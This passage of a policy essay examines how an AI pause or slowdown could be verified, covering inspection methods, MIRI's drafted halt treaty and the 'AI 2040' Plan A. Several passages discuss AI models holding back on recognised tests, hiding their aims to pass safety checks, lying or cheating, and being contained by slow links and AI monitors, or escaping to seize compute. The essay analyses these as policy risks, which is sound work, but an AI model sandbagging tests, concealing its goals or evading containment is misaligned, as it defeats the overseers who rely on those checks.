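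Watching researchers may also expose the most secrets. An inspector who interviews engineers or reads their code can learn their methods, and perhaps recruit an engineer. Governments could use the same monitoring to persecute people. Automated code review would limit both dangers, but inspectors would need to be sure that the right program reads all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

Inspectors would often miss small experiments. About half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, according to a study by Peter Barnett that Scher cites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually want a big computer to test them. Inspectors at the big data centres could look for training methods they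 had never seen before.

Whistleblowers can help expose a secret project today because it needs human experts. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a project might need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, and whistleblowers would matter much less.

### Adding weak checks together

No method is good enough alone, so most proposals combine several. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals shows that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes factory inspections, a chip register, satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues describe six layers. Three monitor chips through built-in security features, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

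Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent methods have chances of 30%, 40% and 50% of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 79%.

The methods may not be independent, because what defeats one often defeats the others. A small site has less cooling equipment for satellites to see, draws less power, and employs fewer people who might talk. Suppose that half of all violators are careless and half are careful:

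| | Satellites | Power records | Whistleblowers | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless violator | 50% | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Careful violator | 10% | 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 69% |

Each method is as good on average as before, but together they now catch 69% of violations instead of 79%. That average overstates how well they would work against the violator that matters most, a rich state with a good intelligence service. They would catch a violator that careful only 42% of the time. Technical methods can also fail together, for example if they all depend on chips with the same hidden flaw.

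Combining detection methods helps only if they cover the same way of cheating. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 79% of violations in registered data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, the overall chance of detection is close to 30%, and spending more on inspecting registered data centres would not raise it. Under the payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that chance would be slightly too low to deter a breakout even at the start of a pause.

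Using more methods also raises the risk of a false alarm. If three independent methods each have a 5% chance of flagging an innocent country, the chance that at least one does is 14%. Baker and colleagues propose responding in stages, first requesting an explanation and then moving to a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown. That is sensible, but each stage leaves less time to respond to a real breakout.

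### Where the checks run out

Koopmanschap and Barten think that verification will fail first at hidden facilities, and that better algorithms will make the problem worse. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that the number falls by two thirds every year. After two years it takes about 11,000, which is close to the limit of what satellites can find. After four it takes about 1,200, and the building looks like a supermarket. The rate is invented, but the number is undoubtedly falling, and better chips reduce it further.

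An agreement could lower its limits in response, as Baker's 2023 study recommended in calling for rules that change with the technology. But lower limits cover more buildings and more ordinary users, and inspectors would have to intrude on all of them. Restricting research would slow the decline if inspectors could enforce the restrictions. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely. They think verification should mainly give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. That time may be enough to prepare for misuse by terrorists, but nobody knows what a defence against an escaped superintelligence would look like.

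Chip counts also can't enforce a rule about what AI systems can do. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability, and researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it. Inspectors could test the finished model, but failing a test doesn't prove that it lacks the skill. It might succeed with better instructions or a little more training, or it might have recognised the test and held back. Scher therefore treats an unexplained jump in test scores as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation. A limit on computing is much easier to check, but it is only a rough substitute for the limit on ability that governments want.

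### Which distrust inspections can answer

Inspections are best at easing doubt about whether a rival will keep its promises. That doubt is the main obstacle to a pause in the Trust world that Roussel and colleagues describe, so good inspections would help there, at least with projects big enough to find.

These checks reveal less about what a rival wants. A country with a hundred registered data centres might plan to use them to dominate the world or to run a commercial business such as advertising. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the difference doesn't matter if the monitoring is good enough, because it would deter even an aggressive state. But the inspected state also has to judge what the inspectors want, which it can't learn from inspections of its own buildings.

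After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and he had good reason, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and the office in charge of hiding his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, but it had suspended them by 1996. Likewise, if China refused to open a military data centre, it might be cheating or only protecting ordinary military secrets, and Beijing would face the same uncertainty if the Pentagon refused. Inspectors from a neutral organisation might help, though working for the UN did not protect the teams in Iraq from CIA infiltration.

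Doubts about a rival's competence fall somewhere in between. A secure cluster could run safety tests on a Chinese model without exposing its weights. But if the tests can't detect a system that is hiding its aims, an honest laboratory could pass every test and still lose control of its model.

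## A drafted treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation MIRI, have drafted an international agreement that would stop anyone, in any country, from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime. The draft's fifteen articles were published in November 2025, with commentary on most of them, and a conference version appeared in July 2026.

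### The case for a full halt

Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to control a superintelligence. Developers can't easily tell which goals training has produced, and they can't manually give a system a particular goal. They haven't solved easier problems either. Users can still talk leading models into producing material that developers try to block, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

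Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so a reader who doubts much of this could still favour one. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

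The comparison with reactor licensing is incomplete, because a regulator who refuses a license knows that the reactor won't run, whereas a government that signs a halt may still face a rival's secret project. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The case for a halt therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how well the halt would work.

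The drafted treaty would halt development early because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared continuing development to driving towards a cliff in fog. An early halt would also be easier to police, because once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train next.

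Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on a short pause late in AI development, during which AI systems would do the safety research. They think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because a system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not try to. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

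The drafted treaty is designed for parties that don't trust each other. China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips, so each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the treaty's staff would have to share everything they learned with both governments. The paper proposing the treaty estimates that a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the two countries halted together but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

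### What people could still train

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. It also sets a limit on hardware. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a facility that inspectors can monitor. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement likens a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The last column shows how long such a cluster would need, if it ran efficiently:

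| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

A university could therefore train a small model for a week without telling anyone. If it wanted to train for a month, it would have to submit all its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.

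The draft treaty would bar companies from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI could keep selling access to GPT-4, which it released in 2023 and trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, less than a hundredth of the original amount. The treaty would limit further training because many developers have published their models and no government can recall the copies. Its technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

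Companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and any chips they couldn't check would have to be switched off. Military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners.

The draft gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. By the estimates in its own appendix, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by day 10, but would need two years to find the smallest. A government could therefore search in good faith and still be in breach after 120 days. The search would be especially hard for China, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

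### From suspicion to action

If American intelligence suspected that a warehouse in China held 5,000 undeclared H100s, Washington would notify Beijing, the council and the head of the technical body. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.

At the efficiency the draft assumes, those chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two days, so the banned run might finish before the explanation arrived. They would need 23 days to reach 10²⁵, which is still only about the scale of GPT-4. The deadlines are too slow to prevent a first violation, but they might be fast enough to stop a project that needed much more computing.

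If Washington weren't satisfied with the explanation, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, China would have 24 hours to open the warehouse. Foreign officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year.

The draft requires the council to approve inspections by consensus, so it can't approve one without China's vote, even when China is the member accused. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, are stricter on paper. Scher's later paper on research restrictions notes that no state may refuse such an inspection, but that no state has ever requested one.

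China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. If the council did find a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. These powers might work well against a smaller country that both members wanted to stop, but between the two countries that matter most, the procedure amounts to an organised negotiation.

If the negotiation fails, Article XII lets any party act against a state or company when there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans, asset freezes, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or bomb the facility.

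In this example, the United States could strike the warehouse without the council's approval. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it would have to stop once China had shut the project down. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or change China's government. China would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a strike that followed these rules.

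China could instead withdraw openly, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, within that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Even then it would remain subject to Article XII. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how weak such barriers can be. Scher and colleagues mention stronger ones, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

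### Checking the research ban

Because better methods could offset the limits on training, the draft also restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. The technical body would decide which of the restricted research to forbid and which only to monitor.

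In his 2025 talk, Scher called the verification of this ban a "question mark" and his list of methods a "kitchen sink approach". His later paper offers more methods, but small experiments could still escape detection. His most hopeful argument is that if governments made the research a crime, most scientists would obey the law and investors would take their money elsewhere, so the ban could reduce research without catching everyone. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

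This argument works better for companies and universities than for a secret state project, whose staff would be breaking the law on their government's orders. It also assumes that governments can pass such a law, but in the United States a ban on publishing research might violate the First Amendment. Scher's closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

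AI systems that do research would make the ban harder to check. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up its own development, a permitted model running on permitted chips could do forbidden research, and inspectors would have to examine what people asked it to do. Monitoring machines this closely would raise fewer objections than monitoring people. But Scher and colleagues admit that checking how models are used will get harder as the models improve, and might become impossible.

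### How fast the limits would wear out

Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds a year. A year after DeepSeek-V3, a developer could therefore expect to match it with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would allow. To keep equally capable models out of reach, the technical body would have to tighten both limits every year:

| Years of normal progress | Training limit (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster |
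|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than one H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | A fifth of an H100 |

MIRI's summary puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues don't know whether that is possible, but they are sure it isn't desirable.

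The research ban is supposed to prevent this. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, cutting effort to 10% of today's level would stretch the four years to forty, and cutting it to 1% would stretch them to four hundred. But progress isn't proportional to effort. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind most of today's leading models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress. A small group could make a discovery like that in secret, and the technical body might not notice until somebody used it.

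The draft's voting rules could also prevent the tighter limits that progress in AI would make necessary. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may tighten the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless every council member accepts it. Requiring consensus reassures countries that distrust a rival, because the rival can't loosen the limits alone, but it also lets any one country refuse to tighten them. A government that had secretly found a better training method would have a good reason to refuse.

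The limits also count only the computation used in training, but some newer models do better when they compute for longer before answering. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness and say that delay could make the agreement less effective. They believe it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once. The version published in July 2026 repeats that claim in the same words, although the permitted models had become more capable by then. The basic design may still work, but the specific limits were set for AI as it was in 2025.

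### Deterrent or provocation

Scher and colleagues deliberately included military action in the draft treaty. They argue that states would probably attack a project they thought might kill everyone, whatever a treaty said, so the text should set out when an attack is justified and where it must stop. A clear threat should also deter cheating better than a vague one. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances of former enemies against an urgent shared threat.

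Article XII fixes some faults of MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. The parties would have agreed on the line in advance, and inspectors could often see whether anyone had crossed it. The line also comes much earlier, as Abecassis recommended in his critique of MAIM. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a violator couldn't excuse itself by claiming an innocent purpose.

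That presumption could also make a modest violation look like an emergency, even though a model trained slightly over the limit might be no better than one that millions of people already use. The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker judges this first and the council reviews it afterwards. If the United States attacked China, it could veto a finding against itself, and China would then have to keep its promise not to retaliate, relying on the United States' word that the attack was justified.

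The precedents don't settle whether enforcement would work between great powers. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea built them despite sanctions. The threat of attack might therefore deter a company or a weak state, but it would be much less credible against China or the United States.

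For a country that stayed out, Article XII would be close to an ultimatum. The country would not have agreed to accept an attack, and members would refuse to sell it AI chips. Access to chips would be a reward for joining, as Scher and colleagues say, but a government outside the agreement might see only the threat.

Article XII would be less dangerous if an accused council member couldn't veto an inspection. Under the current draft, a country that fears a hidden project may have to choose between accepting a refusal and attacking. If the project doesn't exist, an inspection could prevent a war by showing that the suspected site is empty.

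### Whether anyone would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They also acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry money, risk exposing secrets, and give governments powers they could abuse, though they think a superintelligence controlled by a private company or a few officials would be a worse threat to freedom. American negotiators could object that the draft would end their country's chance to extend its technological lead, while the other side could object that American companies would keep the better models they had already built.

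They expect attitudes to change if leaders come to understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. This may be true of a government that is certain superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that puts the risk at 10% might prefer a halt over a race but still be tempted to cheat.

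A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements going back to 2017 to show that Beijing has been willing to discuss global AI governance. Letting Americans approve training runs in Chinese laboratories would be a much larger concession. Negotiations could also make the problem worse at first. Scher warned in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use the year to build a secret data centre.

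### Who would end the halt

The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles don't define what would count as proof that superintelligence was safe. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions in the accompanying paper. Researchers would need a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) over several years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

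In practice, the American and Chinese governments, together with any other powers that had joined the council, would decide whether to lift the ban, because that would take an amendment and an amendment needs only the council's consensus. Other countries could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote, and the draft gives independent scientists no formal say. If the council still had only two members, they could agree to restart development over the objections of every other country, or either could keep the halt in place after nearly everyone else thought it safe to proceed.

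## A verified slowdown: the AI 2040 plan

If governments agree to a halt with no end date, they don't know how long they must maintain it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a plan with dates. It describes, year by year, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve under inspection until it matches the best human experts. They hold it at that level from 2035 and go on to superintelligence in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

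Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors offer the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. They think it plausible enough to aim for, but one of them, answering a reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, wrote that it "probably won't happen". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the authors expect, including by trying to thwart America. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed to the plan but isn't one of its named authors.) The story can therefore explore whether a good policy would survive a hostile China, but it can't show that an American government would adopt the policy or carry it out well.

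### From the deal to the restart

In the story, a series of alarming advances convinces Washington that it can't control events while the race continues. Its analysts still warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because its leaders have similar worries and are losing the race, so an enforced tie suits them.

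Plan A lets China catch up, which largely answers the objection that a freeze would keep China in second place. But it gives Washington a new reason to object, because America would give up the lead that Amodei wants to widen. In return, America would no longer have to fear that China might take the lead. An official who fears both China and losing control of AI might accept that trade, but one who thinks America is winning safely would not.

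The deal begins with a temporary shutdown. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba resume training more capable systems, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies still sell their systems, and people worldwide can use them. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, though they get little say.

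Equal AI doesn't guarantee equal power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven industry to monitored zones and caps the growth of each country's computers and robots at fourfold a year.

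From 2035, the plan holds AI capabilities at the level of top human experts. According to AI 2040, people could keep such systems under control even if the systems had aims of their own. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Guards would search everyone who left, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Development stops at this level because these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. A vast number of expert-level systems then work on alignment, and people check what they produce.

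One reader doubted that people would still be in charge after years among millions of such systems. The reply, in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, was that if control doesn't work at that level, the pause should come at a lower one. That is sensible, but regulators would have to discover the problem through tests before the systems exploited it.

In the story, researchers have AI systems they can trust by 2040. Governments give these systems the final say over a few decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, but keep control of ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, though Alexander treats that timing as a storytelling convenience in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that if the trusted systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

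### What each side could check

Both countries would follow new chips from the factory to licensed customers and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. AI 2040 estimates that the two countries would find 98.5% of the existing chips. Nearly all chips would then go to registered data centres that the other country could inspect.

Equipment at these sites would show each country what the other was running. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. That is optimistic compared with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which allows several years for strong physical security. The shutdown at the start helps, because chips that are switched off don't need such equipment.

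Once training resumes, the inspectors would have a harder job than under MIRI's draft treaty, because they would have to judge each system's ability as well as the computation used to train it.

The plan addresses this mainly through "total research transparency", under which companies would publish their methods but keep their finished models private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that people could then learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. A company would find it harder to hide a dangerous breakthrough, and a government would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. Publication would also help more companies in more countries build systems nearly as good as the best. The aim is a world with many comparable systems, which would be harder for any one government or company to dominate.

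A company also has less reason to look for a better method if its competitors will get it at once. Readers doubted that this would slow research much, because companies still benefit from being first and the freedom to publish attracts good researchers. Romeo Dean, a co-author, found the point about researchers compelling. A reader told the AI Futures Project that Dean had said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation.

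It isn't obvious that regulation could do much to slow the improvement of AI methods. Another reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter, and they write to an American regulator that has 200 staff and a hundred other complaints. By the time the regulator has reached its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. The method spreads in this example even though nobody cheats. The reader thought that governments could slow the improvement of methods by a factor of two at most, and would do better to control chips, which are physical objects.

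### Publishing dangerous methods

Published methods would also reach terrorists and secret military projects. Anyone could apply them to models companies have already released for download, and no government could withdraw a method once it was public.

AI 2040 assumes that methods will leak. It calls for progress to come mainly from additional chips, because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an idea. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer to other projects, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware.

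One reader wanted the opposite policy, with criminal penalties for spreading new methods, and with Chinese and American officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. The reply was that if the two governments learned of an extremely efficient method unknown to anyone else, each could use it in secret. Penalties for sharing ideas would also make it harder for outsiders to judge a company's claims about safety.

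Neither secrecy nor openness would work well if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few ordinary machines. Two governments could use the method if it were kept secret, and everyone could if it were published. Openness is the better choice if such discoveries are rare and the usual danger is a company hiding what it is doing, but it is a serious mistake if such a discovery is likely before 2040.

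### Compute within a rival's reach

Inspectors can report a violation, but they can't stop a government from expelling them and using its registered chips for whatever it likes. Plan A deals with this by putting each country's newest compute where the other can destroy it. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction and discuss it on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. In the story, many American data centres end up in Mongolia, on China's border.

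If either America or China broke the agreement, the other could destroy the chips the violator would need to benefit from the breach, so neither would have to believe the other's promises.

Exposing only the newest chips would be enough because the stock of chips grows so quickly. If a country's stock grows fourfold every year, the chips it added in the past year make up three quarters of the total, and those from the past two years make up fifteen sixteenths. A country that lost two years' worth would have to race with a sixteenth of its compute. If growth slowed, the older chips at home would make up a larger share of the total, and the threat would weaken.

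The threat of sabotage is more credible under Plan A than under MAIM because the countries would have agreed on the rules beforehand, and because an attack on a remote site in Mongolia would be less provocative than one on the American mainland. But it would still be an attack on American property, possibly with American staff inside.

A country might also attack for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwan. It would expect to lose its own exposed chips in return, so the arrangement discourages a surprise attack as long as the victim can still hit back. But the damage from a mistake would grow every year, because the plan pays each American a dividend that is tied to the supply of compute and rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Destroying the data centres would then take away much of the population's income, which makes cheating less attractive but also means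 that an attack on a false alarm would be a national disaster.

(One reader remarked that investors might not be enthusiastic about putting their data centres under the threat of Chinese bombing.)

### A hidden Chinese project

*AI 2040* also considers the case where China signs the deal but cheats from the start, diverting chips from a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that, if America carries out its side competently, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate in *Additional research for Plan A* is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project.

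In the story, the secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents and takes its electricity from a hydroelectric dam. It would need a large source, because that many H100s would draw at least 500 megawatts, though newer chips would need less for the same computing power. The world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. The project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power used for AI research elsewhere.

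It can read everyone's published methods, but it can run far fewer experiments and train much smaller models. AI 2040 calculates that it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The plan takes eleven years, so it would finish first, but not by a wide margin.

The project also falls further behind in computing power. Auditors track new chips, so it can't easily get more, and one reader believed that most of its existing chips would break after about five years. The story allows the United States alone 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032. The median estimate for the project, 1.5 million, would be 0.03% of that. If inspectors discovered the project late, the countries that had complied could still outpace it, provided they were willing to restart.

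This analysis is less certain than its precise figures suggest. AI 2040 says that many people on the team had different intuitions about it and that substantial uncertainty remains. It also matters a great deal when the deal starts. In the story, it starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, and one author wrote that a later start would make secret projects much more worrying.

Readers also asked about a secret project that found a radically better design, perhaps one modelled on the brain. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that discoveries which work with so little computing power seem rare, and that the worry would be greater if somebody could show why Plan A would lead to more effort to find them. One possible reason is that, if the plan succeeds, there would be AI systems as good as the best human researchers after 2035, and a government that smuggled out a copy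 could run many of them on 500,000 chips. The data centres' slow connections and searches are meant to prevent this, so much of the covert-project analysis depends on how well they work against a data centre's own government.

### What to do with less agreement, or more

Plan A needs two governments to act together. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, used the letters A to D in 2025 to rank plans by how much willingness there is to deal with the danger. AI 2040 also describes a near-total halt, called Plan S.

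- **Plan B.** The US government makes an American lead a top security priority and spends perhaps one to three years of it on safety. Fear of the rival comes first, and Amodei's proposal is similar.
- **Plan C.** One leading company spends most of its lead on safety without much help from government. It puts loss of control first, but it has only months before its competitors catch up.
- **Plan D.** The leading company doesn't take loss of control very seriously, and a small group of employees does what it can. Fear of falling behind, whether a foreign or a domestic competitor, largely sets the pace.
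- **Plan S.** Governments ban AI research for an indefinite period, and it becomes as taboo as cloning people. Fear of losing control comes first.

Plan A, written by the AI Futures Project, is the only one of the five plans that tries to give the two fears equal weight. The project calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

A reader suggested a tougher version of Plan S in which governments destroy many of the existing chips, chip factories, and chipmaking machines. The reader thought that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years, time governments could use to revive the agreement.

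AI 2040 responds that giving up advanced chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a small secret project more dangerous. A project with 100,000 chips gains little in a world with billions of them, but it might be the only serious AI project left in a world without advanced chips. After a decade of undetected progress, it could be a few years from superintelligence.

The reader answered this too, arguing that a hidden AI that found a way to seize part of Plan A's vast computing network would have an army of robots ready to use. In a world without the network or the robots, the AI would have to build them, and somebody would probably notice.

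### Slowdown and halt compared

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed version of a halt, so it makes the clearest comparison:

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft halt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI improves until 2035, then stops until 2040 | AI stops near its present level, perhaps for decades |
| What inspectors check | Where chips are, and whether AI stays below a rising ceiling | Where chips are, and whether anyone trains beyond fixed limits |
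| Research methods | Companies publish them | Governments ban or monitor the most dangerous kinds |
| If the deal fails | The race resumes with expert-level AI, many more chips and more safety research | The race resumes with weaker AI and less help from AI on safety |

The halt is easier to check and leaves more room for error. Plan A offers more to the people who live under it, including cures for diseases and large incomes, and a government that gains from an agreement has more reason to stay in it.

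The AI 2040 plan's main argument for moving faster is that agreements don't last. Astral Codex Ten points out that START and its successor, New START, held for a few decades before Russia and America fell out over Ukraine, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years that Plan A needs, but only a 21% chance of lasting through a 30-year halt.

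That is a good argument against assuming a halt would last for decades. It is also a reason to worry about Plan A, which would collapse before 2040 in 43% of cases if the same figure applies.

### If the agreement collapsed

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the additional chips "dry tinder". While the agreement lasts, the rules stop companies from using them to push AI towards superintelligence. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, Davidson objects that companies and governments could quickly redirect the chips if the agreement failed. In 2032, America's permitted chips could do in four days a computation that would take every AI chip in the world 100 days at the start of 2029. Davidson fears that the redirected chips could cause a sudden intelligence explosion that a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented.

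A defender of Plan A can reply that the danger depends on how much people know about alignment as well as how fast they develop AI. Several years of alignment research by expert-level AI might make even a hurried project much safer than one today. And if the agreement failed because one side broke it, the other could destroy the offender's newest chips before they had been used much.

These replies are stronger for a collapse in 2039 than in 2032. By 2032 the chips would have multiplied, but the systems meant to solve alignment wouldn't exist yet. Destroying the chips would require a quick decision, but some agreements end slowly, as both sides withdraw gradually and neither does anything that justifies an attack.

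Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing now carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and completing either agreement leaves a 5% risk. Suppose also that each agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. If a 30-year halt collapses, the race that follows also carries a 40% risk.

| Risk of a race after Plan A collapses | Overall risk, Plan A | Overall risk, halt | Risk of racing now |
|---|---|---|---|
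| 40% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 60% | 29% | 32% | 40% |
| 90% | 42% | 32% | 40% |

Plan A does better than the halt if collapse makes the race only moderately worse, because it finishes sooner, but it is worse than never signing if collapse makes the race close to fatal. The example somewhat understates the halt's benefits, since safety research would continue during it. If that research cut the later race's risk from 40% to 30%, the halt's overall risk would be 25%, lower than Plan A's in the second row. Even a halt that failed would have postponed the danger, perhaps by many years.

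AI 2040 takes the dry-tinder objection seriously enough to call for a rival scenario that limits chips and lets methods improve. In its view, that version would be easier to enforce than its own plan. One reader guessed that restricting chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The drawback is that a secret project would benefit from better methods but not from more chips elsewhere. This version would therefore have less dry tinder and a greater risk from hidden sites.

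### Five years below the ceiling

From 2035 to 2040, both countries would have systems that could do AI research as well as the best people, and enough chips to run enormous numbers of them. A government that took over its own registered data centres might get far ahead very quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how the time available to respond shrinks as chips accumulate. In its main example, a pause is worthwhile for only about 19 months, while Plan A's pause lasts 60. The model assumes compute doubles every six months, the same fourfold yearly growth that Plan A permits.

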